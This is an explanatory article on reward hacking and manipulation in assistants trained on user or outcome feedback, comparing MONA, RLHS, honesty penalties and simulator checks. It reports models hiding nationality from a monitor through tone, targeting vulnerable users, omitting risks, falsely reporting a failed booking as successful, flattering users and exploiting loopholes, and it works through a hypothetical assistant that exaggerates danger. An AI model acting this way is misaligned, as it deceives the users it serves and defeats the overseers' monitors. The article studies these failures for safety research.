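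MONA aims to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, in which a model takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would reject. In one experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then used its summaries to accept or reject them. The training data favored some nationalities, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. For example, it described the same finances more skeptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this.

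When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of running a fixed copy of the decision-maker forward, the code reappeared. They present this as a warning about hindsight feedback and name Liang and colleagues' method, RLHS. RLHS is open to the same problem because it also rewards a reply according to what a fixed simulated user does with it. An assistant could learn wordings that work on the simulated user for reasons that don't apply to real people.

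But MONA doesn't solve the problem that RLHS was designed for, because flattering someone takes a single step and an overseer who likes flattery will approve it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that MONA may reduce performance, since the model won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't foresee. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they consider today's risks limited. The two methods guard against different failures, and a developer could reasonably use an expert's forecast to check replies that score well in hindsight.

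### When the best outcome comes from a lie

RLHS removes the reward for giving users false hope but still leaves a reward for exaggerating danger. Reply C, which greatly exaggerates the danger of missing a tablet, leads to controlled blood pressure in 79.2% of users, compared with 76% for reply B. A reward based only on blood pressure would therefore teach the assistant to frighten users. A rater who knows the outcome might not object to reply C, because the user followed the warning and is well.

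A longer horizon helps only if enough people discover the exaggeration and lose trust (more than 37.5% of them in the two-episode example). They may never discover it, because someone who was frightened into taking every tablet doesn't find out what missing one would have done, and the warning appears to have worked.

A longer horizon can also do harm, because an assistant rewarded over months could gain by first making a person dependent on it and then using that influence. MONA would remove the reward for creating that dependence, but also the direct penalty for losing trust, so the overseer would have to anticipate that loss.

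Evaluators therefore need to look at both how an assistant changes people's behavior and how much. Reply C, for example, would do well on a test of blood pressure but badly on a test for manipulative techniques. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses such techniques and how far the conversation changes people's beliefs and behavior, in experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India.

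### Learning whom to manipulate

An assistant trained on user feedback can learn to treat users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told an AI therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

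In another setting, simulated users who took a harmful step had a good experience at first and rated later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks so that more users would take the step. Hindsight feedback given too early could also train a model to leave out the risks of stopping the tablets, because the person feels better a week after stopping.

Williams and colleagues had little success with the remedies they tried. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data, even at 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked somewhat better, but sometimes made the manipulation subtler. For example, a booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that a failed booking had succeeded and instead began talking users out of the trip. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often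 did not change.

The researchers constructed these settings and decided what each kind of user would reward. The results show that a model can learn to identify vulnerable users during training if rewards differ in this way, but they don't show how often this happens in commercial training.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (November 2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues examined what happens when a model can't tell which users want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to comfort simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted this reassurance. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were to blame for a conflict, using the community's verdict as the correct answer.

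For every 10-point increase in the share of validation seekers, the model cleared posters who were at fault 3 to 4 percentage points more often. It became more lenient toward everyone but still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who were not as well as before. Asking for honesty did not measurably protect posters. The rate at which the model wrongly cleared them rose by 11 points among those who asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points among those who made no request.

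When users' goals were visible during training, the model mostly favored particular users, as in the 2024 study. It judged at least 96% of the posters who wanted validation to be not at fault, whether or not they were, and was stricter with the rest. Hiding personal information from an assistant therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it can make the assistant lenient toward everyone instead of flattering a few people.

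Training without validation seekers left the Qwen model where it had started. Developers who use simulated users can choose the mix of users, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that they report it. A company that trains on real users' reactions has less control over the mix. Of six usable models that other groups had released after similar training, five were also more likely than their original versions to clear at-fault posters who asked for honesty. However, the models differed in other ways too, and a preregistered prediction about two of them held for only one.

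### Remedies and what they cost

**Honesty constraints** deal with reply C most directly. Suppose a checker flags exaggerated claims and training subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for each flagged reply. The checker flags reply C 20% of the time and wrongly flags reply B 5% of the time. Reply B then scores higher if

(0.20 − 0.05) × λ > 0.792 − 0.76

so λ has to be more than about 0.21. But training may find a subtler wording of C that the checker flags only 6% of the time. The penalty would now have to exceed 3.2, and at that level its false alarms cost reply B 0.16. That reduces B's score from 0.76 to 0.60, no better than a vague reply that the checker never flags and that helps no more than A. A stronger penalty can therefore make an assistant evasive if the checker isn't accurate. A checker for false statements also misses one-sided advice and omissions, such as the cheaper dishwasher.

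**Objectives that ignore changes to the user** remove the gain from manipulation without having to detect it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and an ordinary agent pushes them into the river. The alternative is to calculate the reward as if the person were still standing on the path, so that pushing them gains nothing. In general, the agent maximizes

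the reward after its action, with the protected part of the world as it would have been after a default action

In the tablet example, the protected part could be the user's fear and the default could be reply B. Reply C would then be scored as if users were only as frightened as they would be after B. If the extra fear is the only reason fewer people stop after C, C scores 0.76 and ties with B. Even a weak honesty rule could then break the tie.

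Deciding what to protect is difficult because advice works by changing people's minds. If the objective ignored every change in belief, replies A, B and C would all score the same, and training would not reward the assistant for informing anyone. The developer would have to separate fear caused by exaggeration from fear caused by accurate information. The developer also could not get the number from an experiment, since nobody can show a person reply C while keeping their fear at the level that B would produce. They would have to use a simulation or make further assumptions.

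The method also removes only the incentive to change the user, so the user may still change. In a simulated recommender system, it slowed the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but tastes still drifted because users came to like whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, an assistant with no incentive to frighten users may still frighten them if frightening language is common in its training text.

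**Penalties for changing preferences** do address side effects, but they discourage good changes too. In the earlier example of the lower dose, accurate information moved the person's weight on dizziness from 0.1 to 0.5, and false reassurance moved it to 0.9. Suppose training scores the outcome by the person's final standard and subtracts k times the change in weight:

- False reassurance, then stopping: 8.5 − 0.8k
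- Accurate information, then a lower dose: 7.0 − 0.4k
- No change, and keeping the tablets: 7.4

When k is above about 1.4, false reassurance no longer scores highest. But no value of k makes accurate information the best choice, because saying nothing always scores at least 0.4 more. A penalty like this would also work against systems designed to broaden people's interests. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest, for example, reward recommendations that lead people to engage with subjects outside their established interests.

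**Limits on exploiting simulator errors** are necessary because training favors replies that exploit them, even if nobody intends this. Suppose a world model gives people who replace their tablets with an herbal supplement a 90% chance of controlled blood pressure, when the true figure is 40%. People who keep taking their tablets have an 80% chance. An assistant that persuades 80% of users to switch scores 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.88, well above reply B, but the true result is 0.48. This can happen even when the world model never reads the conversation, so the condition behind RLHS doesn't prevent it.

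An assistant can also learn to exploit errors in the simulated user. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones and found that the simulation was least accurate about how customers respond to pressure. After a sales pitch, real customers went on considering the purchase 45% of the time, and simulated ones 75%. After a hard push to close the sale, simulated customers resisted half as much as real ones. An assistant trained on these simulated customers would overestimate how well pressure works.

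In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) simulated 72 settings governed by rules. Of these, 32 were based on real regulations with known loopholes that later amendments had closed. The researchers removed the amendments and trained a model only to improve its simulated results, without mentioning loopholes. On average, the model rediscovered 61% of the known loopholes. Larger penalties and limits on how far training could change the model slowed its search for loopholes but didn't stop it.

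The loopholes were in the rules, so Liu and colleagues also checked whether the model was exploiting the simulator itself. They found that the model couldn't reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. A developer could run the same check on an assistant, though a model may learn to write high-scoring replies without being able to predict which replies will score high.

Developers commonly keep the trained model close to the original by penalizing the distance between them. The penalty also limits useful changes, and distance is a poor measure of harm. When Zhang and colleagues compared models at the same distance from the original, those trained with more validation seekers still cleared more people who were at fault.

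Another precaution is to test the assistant on a simulator that wasn't used to train it. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant with a language model instructed to play the user, and another with a simulator trained on real users' messages. The first assistant's scores rose in training but dropped sharply with the other simulator. In a study with 283 people, it won only 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The second assistant kept its gains with the unfamiliar simulator and won 58%. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator thus correctly predicted that the first assistant's gains would not carry over to people, although two simulators built from similar models may share mistakes.

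A developer can also train on the lowest score from several world models. If one of them correctly assigned the herbal supplement a 40% chance, the assistant that recommends it would score 0.48, less than B. This method makes an assistant too cautious, because new advice that works would also score badly whenever the models' predictions about it differed.

Finally, a developer can pause training to run small trials with real people, and stop training when simulated scores keep rising but real outcomes don't improve. These trials need more people as the assistant improves. About 130 people per group can show that B beats A, but confirming a further gain as small as C's advantage over B would take about 2,700 per group and another 90 days.
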